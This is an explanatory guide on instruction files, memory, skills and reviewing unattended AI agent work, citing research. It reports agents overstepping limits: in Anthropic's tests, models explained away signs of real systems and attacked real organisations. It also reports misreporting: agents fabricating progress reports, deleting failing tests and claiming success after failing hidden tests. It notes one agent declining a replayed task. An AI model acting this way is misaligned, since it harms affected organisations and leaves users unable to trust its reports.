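In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open and nobody had noticed. The instructions also didn't state which systems were in scope, so there was no written limit when the technical one failed.

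The models saw considerable evidence that the systems were real, but they tended to disregard it or explain it away. Anthropic first reported that they seemed to have acted believing that everything was simulated. After investigating more closely, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. In one experiment, the company showed separate copies of one model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

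Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope because the test network could reach it. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An explicit statement of scope might therefore have helped.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but that its models should behave well even when isolation fails. It considers the behaviour seen in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack. This is the company's assessment of its own models, and it has engaged METR to investigate independently.

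A false statement about the agent's surroundings could still do harm in an office. A user who writes "this is only a test copy, so change whatever you like" has authorised the agent to treat every action as reversible. If the file is actually the live customer database, the agent may notice today's orders arriving and carry on anyway. The user could add, "If you see any sign that this is the live database, stop and tell me." Since the models in Anthropic's tests explained such signs away, the user should also make sure before leaving that the agent's account can't open the live database.

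## Standing instructions, and when more instruction makes results worse

A warning to stop at any sign of the live database applies to every job that uses customer records. The user could repeat it in each task brief, but would sooner or later forget. Standing instructions avoid this because the agent reads them on every run. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* calls such text guidance, meaning general conventions the agent should follow, whereas a brief mostly tells the agent to do one thing.

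In software projects, standing instructions are usually kept in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these files in the main folder of 6,006 of 22,854 popular projects (26.3%).

### How standing instructions reach the model

Codex looks for AGENTS.md files once per run, before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. An organisation, a project and an individual user can each have their own CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The harness joins these files, so if two conflict, the model receives both.

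Instructions that are too long or too specialised to load every time can go in a skill, which is a package of instructions for one kind of work, such as reviewing code. The agent loads a skill only when the user asks for it or the task seems to need it. Agents can also keep notes for themselves. For example, Claude Code's automatic memory stores things like build commands and the user's preferences, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that memory in each session.

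| Text | Who writes it | When the model receives it | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task brief | The user | At the start of one run | What this job needs |
| Instruction file | The user or their team | At the start of every run | What every job needs |
| Skill | The user, their team or an outside supplier | When the agent or the user calls for it | What one kind of job needs |
| Agent memory | The agent | At the start of every run, up to a limit | What earlier runs taught it |

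Memory is especially risky in unattended work because a wrong note can influence the next run before anyone reads it. The agent that set the login expiry to thirty minutes might also note that thirty is correct, and later runs would treat the mistake as fact. Anthropic suggests telling the agent to record why each lesson mattered and to delete notes that turn out to be wrong. That helps only if something reveals the error. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement from six weeks of using agents to manage a job search, language study and household administration. The agents could add log entries freely but needed the owner's approval to change a rule.

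### How a correction becomes a rule

Anthropic recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude repeats a mistake or the user retypes a correction from the last session. In the login example, the programmer would write "Logins expire after sixty minutes", and the agent wouldn't have to guess in later runs. The developers in Park and colleagues' study were doing this when they updated their files after a review.

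*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, and 77.78% said they change rules to correct the AI's errors. They typically add a new prohibition and leave the existing rules alone. The corrections seem to have some effect. Across 160 rule changes in real projects, average compliance with the rule rose from 49% before the change to 72% after, although developers may have fixed some of the files themselves.

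People rarely delete rules from an agent's instruction file. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects and found that the number in a file more than tripled, on average, over its lifetime. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti argues that anyone can add a line in seconds, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, and people forget. Testing can't easily replace that knowledge. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless even though one of them is needed. The median file has 39 instructions, so there are about 550 billion possible combinations to test.

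Maintainers therefore tend to leave the file alone until they lose patience and rewrite it. About two thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of the file. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow through a rewrite, growth then resumed at a faster rate than before.

Capping the length of one file may only move the text elsewhere. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, after which an automatic check limited its size. Rules moved into skills and other files, and the total length kept rising until a manual clean-up cut it by a third. Three weeks later it had grown another 27%.

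Chakrabarti recommends writing the reason for each instruction beside it, in a comment that is visible to the people and agents who maintain the file but hidden from the working agent. In a simulation where models maintained prompts over 51 rounds, the prompts ended up about three times as long as necessary without comments but only 1.4% too long with them, and worked equally well. Claude Code already makes this possible, because it strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives the file. Yet only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's real projects came with a reason.

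### Rules that conflict or go out of date

The more rules a file contains, the more likely two of them are to conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file that accidentally included two conflicting rules. One rule said to do exactly what the task asked. The other said to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The tasks didn't ask for these keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Its own tests passed, so it often reported complete success.

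Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the hidden tests assumed that the task should take priority. Conflicts may often do less damage than these results suggest. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examined how a file's structure affects whether agents follow its instructions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that length, order and contradictory instructions each had no statistically significant effect over 1,650 sessions.

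An instruction can also become outdated and conflict with the work. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

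Xu and Wu attribute this to the way the harness delivers the two sources to the model, the file as a user instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. As a result, models also rank an old line in CLAUDE.md above the code it once described.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in these projects the file was always the outdated source. A team that has agreed on a new convention but hasn't converted its old code yet would need the opposite rule.

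### The claim that detailed steps hurt strong models

A rule can do harm without contradicting anything, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow one where it doesn't fit. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's skills sensibly told the agent to stop and ask before non-essential work if a deadline was close, but it wasn't written with replayed tasks in mind. When the researcher later replayed old tasks on a copy of the files, the computer's clock made past deadlines look imminent, and Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs.

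Other rules make up for a weakness that newer models no longer have. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code's system prompt. The old instruction was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line, because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. That rule was wrong for users who wanted comments and for complex code that needed them. The new instruction is to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including in how many comments it has.

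In July 2026, Anthropic announced in the same article that it had removed over 80% of this system prompt for its more advanced models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, without a measurable drop in their scores on its coding tests. This is good evidence that the models no longer needed much of the text for that kind of work. It doesn't show that the text was doing harm, because the results stayed the same. Some of the material also moved elsewhere, such as the code review instructions, which became a skill. A system prompt written for every customer can't contain facts about one customer's business, but a user's own file can, and a user who cut 80% of it might delete the line about sixty-minute logins.

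In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. Anthropic also says that one short request for brevity works as well as a list of every habit to avoid, but gives no figures for either claim.

OpenAI gives a slightly different warning. It says GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but is also more sensitive to the contents of skills and AGENTS.md files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make the model pause early, which could leave an unattended run idle all night. By this account, a bad line now has more effect, though detail isn't a problem in itself. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files and supplies a sentence that gives the user's instructions priority over a skill's. It also supplies a prompt that makes the model quote the line that made it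 stop, so the user at least knows what to fix.

### What independent experiments found

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve real programming tasks. It used 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such file, and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Four models (Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder) attempted every task without a file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) later compared two newer models on up to 17 tasks from three projects, in a total of 288 runs.

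| Test | Who wrote the file | Success with the file | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 300 tasks | A model | 0.5% lower | Cost up 20% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 tasks | A model | 2% lower | Cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 tasks | The developers | 2.4% higher | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | The developers | 55.6%, against 53.3% without | No significant change in tool calls |
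| Khatri, Codex with GPT-5.5 | The developers | 56.9%, against 58.8% without | No change in tool calls |

None of these differences in success is statistically significant. Khatri's test was also so small that it would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time.

The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' test followed the files. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. Khatri looked at near misses and concluded that the agents had failed at the programming itself, so no fact in the file would have helped.

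Experiments on skills give more varied results. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that well-chosen skills raised success by an average of 16.6 percentage points over 87 tasks, and that concise skills did better than exhaustive ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of that benchmark, in which focused skills raised success by 18.8 points and exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. The largest loss, 39.3 points, came where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting guidance. In web development, *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) found that adding a matching skill lowered average success by 1.3% to 4.2% across four models, mostly on easy tasks, and raised token costs by 72% to 394%.

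One likely reason for the difference is that models have seen a lot of web development, while the benchmark that showed the gains included healthcare, manufacturing and finance, where a model may not know the procedure. The gains may also be smaller in everyday use. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that much of the benefit disappeared when agents had to find skills themselves.

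Rules may help an agent for reasons other than their content. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), randomly chosen rules improved coding agents' performance as much as rules selected by experts. So an agent's good performance with an instruction file doesn't show that each line in it is useful.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested individual rules by replaying five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks. In one, the model checked the newest log entry even after the researcher removed the written rule telling it to. In two others, the old mistake didn't occur even without the automatic safeguard against it. In the fourth, the agent repeated its old mistake of adding a new skill but leaving outdated skill counts in other documents. This happened in all three runs without an automatic check, and in neither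 of the two completed runs with one. Three runs are too few to prove that a rule is obsolete, but all 30 sessions together took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the companies make. Extra instructions often raise costs, and they seem to lower quality mainly when the model already knows the work or when the instructions conflict with something. The experiments don't establish that the harm grows as models get stronger.

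### What a better model still can't infer

The strongest objection to short files is that some lines contain information the model can't get any other way. A better model may know several good ways to find duplicate customers, but it still can't know that this wholesaler counts each branch as a separate customer, or that "no post" in column K means the person has objected to marketing and the company must legally respect that. Without such lines, an agent can finish the job and still break a rule, as happened in Huang and colleagues' test.

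Most of the coding experiments would have missed such failures, because they counted a run as successful if the program worked, even if the code ignored a house convention. One factual line did appear to have an effect in Khatri's results. It was a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than twenty minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. This covers only five tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Despite their results, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend a file for conventions that the project doesn't document elsewhere.

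Chakrabarti's study also suggests that careless cutting does harm. In 11 real projects, rewrites had reduced the instruction files from an average of 111 instructions to 27. A model met 37.5% of the requirements tested when given the shorter files and 42.1% when given the originals. When an agent instead pruned the originals using reconstructed reasons for each instruction, it kept an average of 92 instructions, and the model met 44.2% of the requirements.

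### A test for keeping a line

These findings suggest that users should keep lines that state a fact, a preference or a boundary, and try deleting lines that only tell the agent how to do something it can probably work out. A fact here is something about the work that the agent couldn't easily discover. A preference is a choice between acceptable results, such as British or American spelling. A boundary limits what the agent may do.

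Some instructions look like advice on method but serve another purpose. For example, an accountant may insist on calculating a figure one way so that this year's report can be compared with last year's. The user should keep that instruction and add the reason, which helps the agent recognise cases the rule wasn't meant for.

Suppose the office manager at the wholesaler has built up this file over a year of corrections:

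| Line in the file | What it is | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| You are a world-class data analyst. Think carefully, step by step. | Method, and a vague one | Delete it. |
| Customer files are in the Customers folder and orders are in the Orders folder. | A fact the agent can see for itself | Delete it. |
| The Old CRM sheet has been out of date since 2024. Trust the Orders sheet. | Fact | Keep it, and check it whenever the company changes its systems. |
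| Branches of one company are separate customers. | Fact about how this business works | Keep it. |
| To find duplicates, sort by surname and compare each row with the next. | Method | Delete it. Sorting puts "J. Okafor" and "Okafor Catering" far apart if the second has no surname. |
| Never post marketing to anyone with "no post" in column K. They have objected, and the law binds us. | Boundary | Keep it, with its reason. |
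| Copy every workbook to the Backup folder before opening it. | Method that protects something | Replace it with "Never change an original workbook. Work on a copy." |
| Write dates as 12 January 2027. | Preference | Keep it. |
| End every report with exactly five bullet points. | Preference, or a cure for an old model's long reports | Ask who wanted it. If nobody knows, replace it with "Keep reports short." |
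| The catalogue goes to the printer on 12 January. | Fact about one job | Move it to that job's brief. |

The shorter file still has six lines, because the agent needed something in most of the original. It leaves out the surname rule, which was probably the original's most detailed instruction.

Methods in standing instructions may become unnecessary as models improve, so a new model is a good occasion to test them. Facts need updating when the business changes. Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded, more than any other category, although a single day of auditing found 35 of those cases. When a model audited the documents, it caught at most about half of the known errors. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends also having a program check the rules it can, such as the format of a date.

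The user can test a deletion by running two or three old tasks with and without the line and comparing the results. This is reasonable for a rule about sorting, where a mistake is easy to see and correct. It is a poor test for a boundary, because a few runs without a violation don't show that the agent will respect the boundary next month, and one failure could send a catalogue to someone who had refused it. Chakrabarti recommends excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning and having a person approve the other deletions.

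## Checking work that nobody watched

An agent with a good brief and accurate standing instructions still makes mistakes, and in an unattended run nobody notices them as they happen. A longer run is more likely to contain a mistake and gives the agent more time to build on it.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and any error ruins the result. The probability that the whole run succeeds is

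0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the agent checks every step and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the probability becomes

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a job an agent can manage. If p is the chance that a step succeeds, the run's success rate falls to s after this many steps:

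ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The agent in the example has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without checks and about 346 with them.

An early error wastes more work than a late one, though this calculation treats them the same because either ruins the run. An agent that goes wrong at step 5 wastes the next 95 steps. With these numbers and no checks, about 35% of the runs that fail have already gone wrong by step 25, so a check at that point could save three quarters of the work in those runs.

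Early errors can also be harder to find at the end. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse a faulty table or a wrong diagnosis as if it were correct, so the output can be consistent but wrong. In the earlier budget example, all the projections based on the misread spending rate would agree with each other.

An agent's true success rate may be well above the calculated 37%, because many errors aren't fatal. If it mistypes a file name, for example, it gets an error message and tries again. Real steps also differ in difficulty. Opening a workbook almost always works, but choosing between two conflicting addresses may not, so it makes sense to concentrate checks on the few hard decisions.

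One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best one in this test got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes at turn 100 than with a correct one. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, so it probably matters less for current agents.

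The 82% figure also holds only if checking never does harm. If the agent also breaks one correct step in 200 by trying to fix it, the error rate per step is about 0.7% and the run succeeds only 50% of the time, so false alarms cancel most of the benefit. If the agent has misread the brief, it will check every step against the same misreading.

### Tests and regular checks

A user can write the completion test before the run, as the office manager did by requiring the row counts to add up. Osmani considers this the most valuable step for a long run, because the agent can't quietly change what "done" means partway through. Agents sometimes delete failing tests, and Osmani reports that one of Anthropic's harnesses explicitly forbids this. A user can also keep the tests where the agent's account can't edit them.

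Tests are much weaker evidence if the agent writes them. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that when a model writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and users have to check whether the tests match what they wanted. An agent that wrongly assumes logins expire after thirty minutes will write a test for thirty minutes. Its tests can still catch a crash or a typing error, but not the wrong assumption.

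Agents can also test too much. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra tends to test small changes more broadly than necessary. The company supplies a prompt telling the model to broaden or repeat its tests only when a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it.

Periodic checks limit how much work an undetected error can spoil. Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5 to set up a way of checking its own work, run it at an interval the user chooses, and have subagents compare the work with the specification. A good time to check a result is just before a lot of work depends on it. In the catalogue job, that would be after the agent matches the two sheets and before it builds the mailing list.

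It helps to save a copy of the work at each check. Osmani gives the example of an agent that spends four hours on 200 documents and hits an error on the next one. Without saved progress, it has to start again. A saved copy also helps if the user later finds a mistake the checks missed, because the agent can return to a copy made before the mistake.

Regular checks can still miss problems in how the parts fit together. The agent might find that the latest section of a report is fine without noticing that it contradicts the first. A final check should therefore cover the whole result.

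### A second agent as reviewer

Asking an agent whether it has finished is a weak check. Osmani writes that models judge their own work too favourably and say yes too often. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites findings that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reconsidering it without outside evidence, such as a test result.

A separate verifier agent with a fresh context sees the brief and the result but not the reasoning behind the result, so it may be less likely to accept a bad argument. Anthropic says such verifiers tend to do better than self-critique, but gives no figures.

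In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much separate reviewers miss. They took 90 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, judging by stronger tests and a later recheck of every label. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort. They could read the code and run their own tests but couldn't see the stronger ones.

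| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Average cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.01 |

Even in the best setting, the reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong patches, though accepting some of them may have been reasonable. A model that later examined the 55 wrong patches judged that 32 of them had failed a test of something the original problem report didn't require.

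The reviewers were still useful. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% are correct without a reviewer, compared with about 91% of the patches that Opus accepts at medium or high effort. That is a good first filter for about ten cents per patch, but it doesn't replace the user's own review where a mistake would be serious.

Asking the same reviewer again probably adds little. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and the verdict never changed. Raising the effort from low to medium helped Opus much more, reducing the number of wrong patches it accepted from 37 to 26. In some low-effort reviews, the reviewer gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it accepted the patch every time.

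The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer is given. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the steps in agents' runs and found that the models missed flaws in reasoning and small factual errors in long texts. This suggests giving a reviewer a specific question, such as whether each row on the Omitted sheet has a valid reason, instead of a long log and a request to look for problems. Like an agent that criticises a plan, the reviewer also needs any facts that only the user knows, for example that branches are separate customers.

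### Progress claims and the final report

Agents sometimes report work they haven't done. For long runs, Anthropic supplies an instruction for Claude Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool result from the session before reporting progress, and to say if something is unverified, if tests failed, or if it skipped a step. In Anthropic's tests, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates before and after, and the finding is about its own model, so users of other models have good reason to check a few claims against the log.

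Evidence that an action took place doesn't show that it was the right action. In the login example, the agent's report would have passed this audit, because all three tests did pass. The most useful evidence is something the user can judge without repeating the work. Here are some possibilities for the catalogue job, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence that shows little | Evidence the manager can judge |
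|---|---|---|
| I removed the duplicates | The script finished without an error | A list of the 212 merged pairs, side by side |
| Nobody marked "no post" is on the list | I filtered column K | The original has 96 such rows, and all 96 are on the Omitted sheet |
| The printer can use the file | I saved it as a CSV file | The column names and first three rows, read back from the saved file |

The final report is often the first thing the user reads about the run. Agents can write it badly because they have been working with the material for hours. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5 may use dense shorthand or refer to reasoning the user never saw. It recommends asking for the outcome first, then the one or two things the model needs from the user, each explained as if it were new. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1's last message may cover only the last step, and suggests asking for a recap that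 makes sense on its own. In the same guide, Anthropic also suggests asking the model to say exactly what it left out and why.

A report on the catalogue job might read:

> The mailing list is ready and has 3,350 addresses. I left out 850 rows, and the Omitted sheet gives the reason for each. Could you look at 14 pairs that may be the same customer, such as J. Okafor and Okafor Catering at 14 Mill Lane? I kept both entries in every pair. I haven't checked whether the postcodes exist.

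The manager can see from this what to do next and what remains unchecked. But the agent can only report doubts it had. If it was certain that Leeds and York were the same customer, it would have no reason to list them among the uncertain pairs, so the manager still has to check some of the rows.

### Four shortcuts in review

Few people have time to read everything an agent produces. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. The researchers see these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since reading everything would often cancel the time saved. Each shortcut is reasonable in some situations and risky in others.

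Some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One, who doesn't read the intermediate steps, said, "I just look at the plan". This fails whenever the agent departs from the plan. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs in which programming agents frequently did so. It is safer to use the plan as a checklist. The user, or a second agent, can compare the changes with it to find planned items that are missing and changes that weren't planned.

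Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One suggested that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted, but that condition is very hard to meet. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing it doesn't show that the patch is correct.

The stronger tests that Shen and colleagues used give an idea of how often this matters. Other researchers had written them for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 2,184 of 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, or about 20%, failed the stronger ones. The true share of wrong patches may be lower, because a test based on the official solution can fail a different solution that also works. The researchers who wrote the stronger tests had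 already revised or removed tests with this fault for 53 of the 500 problems, but Shen and colleagues still judged 8 of the 60 failed patches they rechecked to be correct.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable for other reasons. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed agents' patches without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

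The reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not solving the problem, so the rejected half included some patches that worked. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Tests are most trustworthy when the requirements are simple and somebody other than the agent wrote the tests, and least trustworthy for requirements that nobody has written down.

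The third shortcut was to glance over the results and assume that any serious problem would stand out. One developer looked at the name and inputs of every function to see whether it belonged, while another spot-checked whether the agent had missed any important files. A glance works well for common or obvious mistakes. If 10% of the rows in the mailing list are wrong, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include a bad row. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only about 40%. Finding a rare but serious mistake, such as a catalogue addressed to somebody marked "no post", requires checking every row, which a program can do in seconds.

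Some developers had the agent produce something easier to review, such as a diagram of how data moves through a large change. This can reveal a missing connection. But the agent draws the diagram, so it may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit". This shortcut fails because a newcomer can't tell a sound method from one that merely looks normal. The user can still test what the product does, ask for a source for each important choice, or show the riskiest part to somebody who knows the field.

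When working in unfamiliar areas, one developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers were similar. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But their mistakes aren't independent if they received the same ambiguous prompt or rely on the same outdated source, so agreement is better evidence against random mistakes than against a shared misunderstanding.

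### What review costs

There are few measurements of review time, and neither of the two below comes from unattended runs. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which verification took up 22.4% of session time. Verification could take up a much larger share of the user's own time in unattended work, because the user spends no time watching or helping. Shen and colleagues cite data on more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Those teams may have changed in other ways too, and longer reviews don't necessarily find more mistakes.

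Part of the burden is the amount of material to check. Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the official solutions. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had worked without a plan at first and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review". When a person will have to check the work, whoever writes the brief can reasonably ask for several small changes that each make sense on their own.

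Unfamiliar work also takes longer to judge. A developer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another only wanted to change a font size, but first spent quite a while working out the agent's code.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they asked the agent to fix one thing, they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts. If a full review takes 40 minutes, reviewing the original work and three rounds of fixes takes 160 minutes. Collecting all the problems before sending the work back would reduce this to two reviews, or 80 minutes. The user can also have the agent make its fixes as a separate change, then read only the differences and rerun the tests on the whole product. A short list of differences may not show how far the effects reach, since changing one shared setting may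 alter every page of a product.

Reviewing less saves time now but leaves the user knowing less about their own project. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that their understanding of code they hadn't written was "very surface level". Another developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues might make decisions in a meeting that depended on knowing exactly what the code did. Developers were happy to check much less when building prototypes, where nobody else depended on the details.

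This loss also affects later briefs, because a programmer who no longer knows how the login module works is less likely to mention what a change must not break, or to notice a bad assumption in a plan. A user who expects to be responsible for the work for years may want to read the central parts carefully even when the tests pass, or write some of them by hand. None of these studies tested whether doing so preserves enough understanding.

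### Correcting a run or starting again

A user who finds a mistake during a run can send a correction, or stop the run and start again with a better brief. OpenAI's mid-turn steering allows corrections without stopping the run. The system finishes the piece of output it is producing and any tools already running on OpenAI's side, then continues from there with the new message included. If the model is waiting for approval or for a result from a tool that the user's own application runs, the correction has to wait too. It can also disappear if the connection drops, so developers should keep a record of what they sent.

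Steering leaves completed work in place, so it suits a new requirement better than a mistake that has already affected much of the work. In OpenAI's example, the user sends a message while the model is drafting a project plan, asking it to keep the project small enough for one developer to finish in two weeks. The model can take that into account from then on. If it had already spent an hour planning a project for ten people, it would also need to find and change everything that depended on the larger team.

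A correction is more likely to work if it addresses the false belief behind the error. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traces defects in agents' code back to false claims in their reasoning. To test the link, the researchers replay a run to just before the end, send a message correcting the claim, and ask the agent to revise its work. Suppose an agent relied on outdated tests and changed the login expiry from sixty minutes to thirty. Telling it to change the number back fixes only one line, but telling it that logins expire after sixty minutes and the tests are out of date gives it a reason to look for other places where it used thirty.

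Some evidence favours restarting. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often failed when they tried to redirect an agent, and models in an experiment by Laban and colleagues tended to stick to an early answer. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history lead to more errors, which also supports restarting, though the finding didn't apply to models that reason first. All this evidence comes from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra changes course when asked, so restarting may be less necessary with current models.

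The choice also depends on how much of the work is sound. Suppose an agent is three hours into the catalogue job, and the manager discovers that it has been merging branches since the end of the first hour. The options are:

| Option | Sound work the agent must repeat | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent and let it continue | None | It may miss some of the merged branches |
| Return to a copy saved after the first hour | None | There may be no such copy |
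| Start again with a better brief | One hour | The new run may go wrong somewhere else |

If there is a saved copy, returning to it is the obvious choice. Without one, restarting may still be cheaper than searching for the wrongly merged rows, because an extra hour of the agent's time often costs less than an hour of the manager's. But Osmani warns that long runs on the strongest models can be expensive. If the agent had gone wrong only in the last five minutes, a correction would make more sense.

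If nobody checks the work until the end, the manager faces the same choice with a finished list, and the saved copies are just as useful. The manager should revise the brief before restarting, because an agent with the same instructions may well make the same mistake. Here, the manager would add "Branches of one company are separate customers" to the brief, and also to the standing instructions if the rule applies to other jobs.

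Restarting doesn't undo anything the agent has done outside its own files. If the first agent had already emailed half the customers to confirm their addresses, the new agent would need a list of those customers and an instruction not to email them again.

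## Choosing work that suits the agent

Whether a job is worth giving to an agent depends mostly on how easily the user can check the result, how much harm a failure does, whether the agent has the information it needs, and how reliably the model does that kind of work. Some jobs need so much briefing and review that the user might as well do them by hand, while others are worth handing over even to an agent that fails half the time.

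Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, suggests asking how quickly the user would notice that the agent had gone wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove that it was right. By these criteria, a job that sounds riskier can be safer to hand over. Osmani would give an agent more freedom to rewrite a payment system's code, if it has strong tests, separate reviewing agents and an easy way back to the old version, than to update documents that have no authoritative source to check them against.

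The table applies these considerations to four jobs at the wholesaler:

| Job | How the manager can check it | What a mistake does | Information needed | Suitable for an unattended run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match last month's payments to invoices | The totals must agree | Costs an hour to correct | In two files | Yes |
| Write product descriptions | By reading them before printing | Leaves a bad line in a draft | Mostly in the product files | Yes, as drafts |
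| Email customers about overdue bills | By reading each email before it goes out | Offends somebody who has paid | In the accounts, if they are up to date | Only the drafting |
| Choose which products to drop | By watching sales for a year | Loses customers | Partly in the manager's head | Only the preparation |

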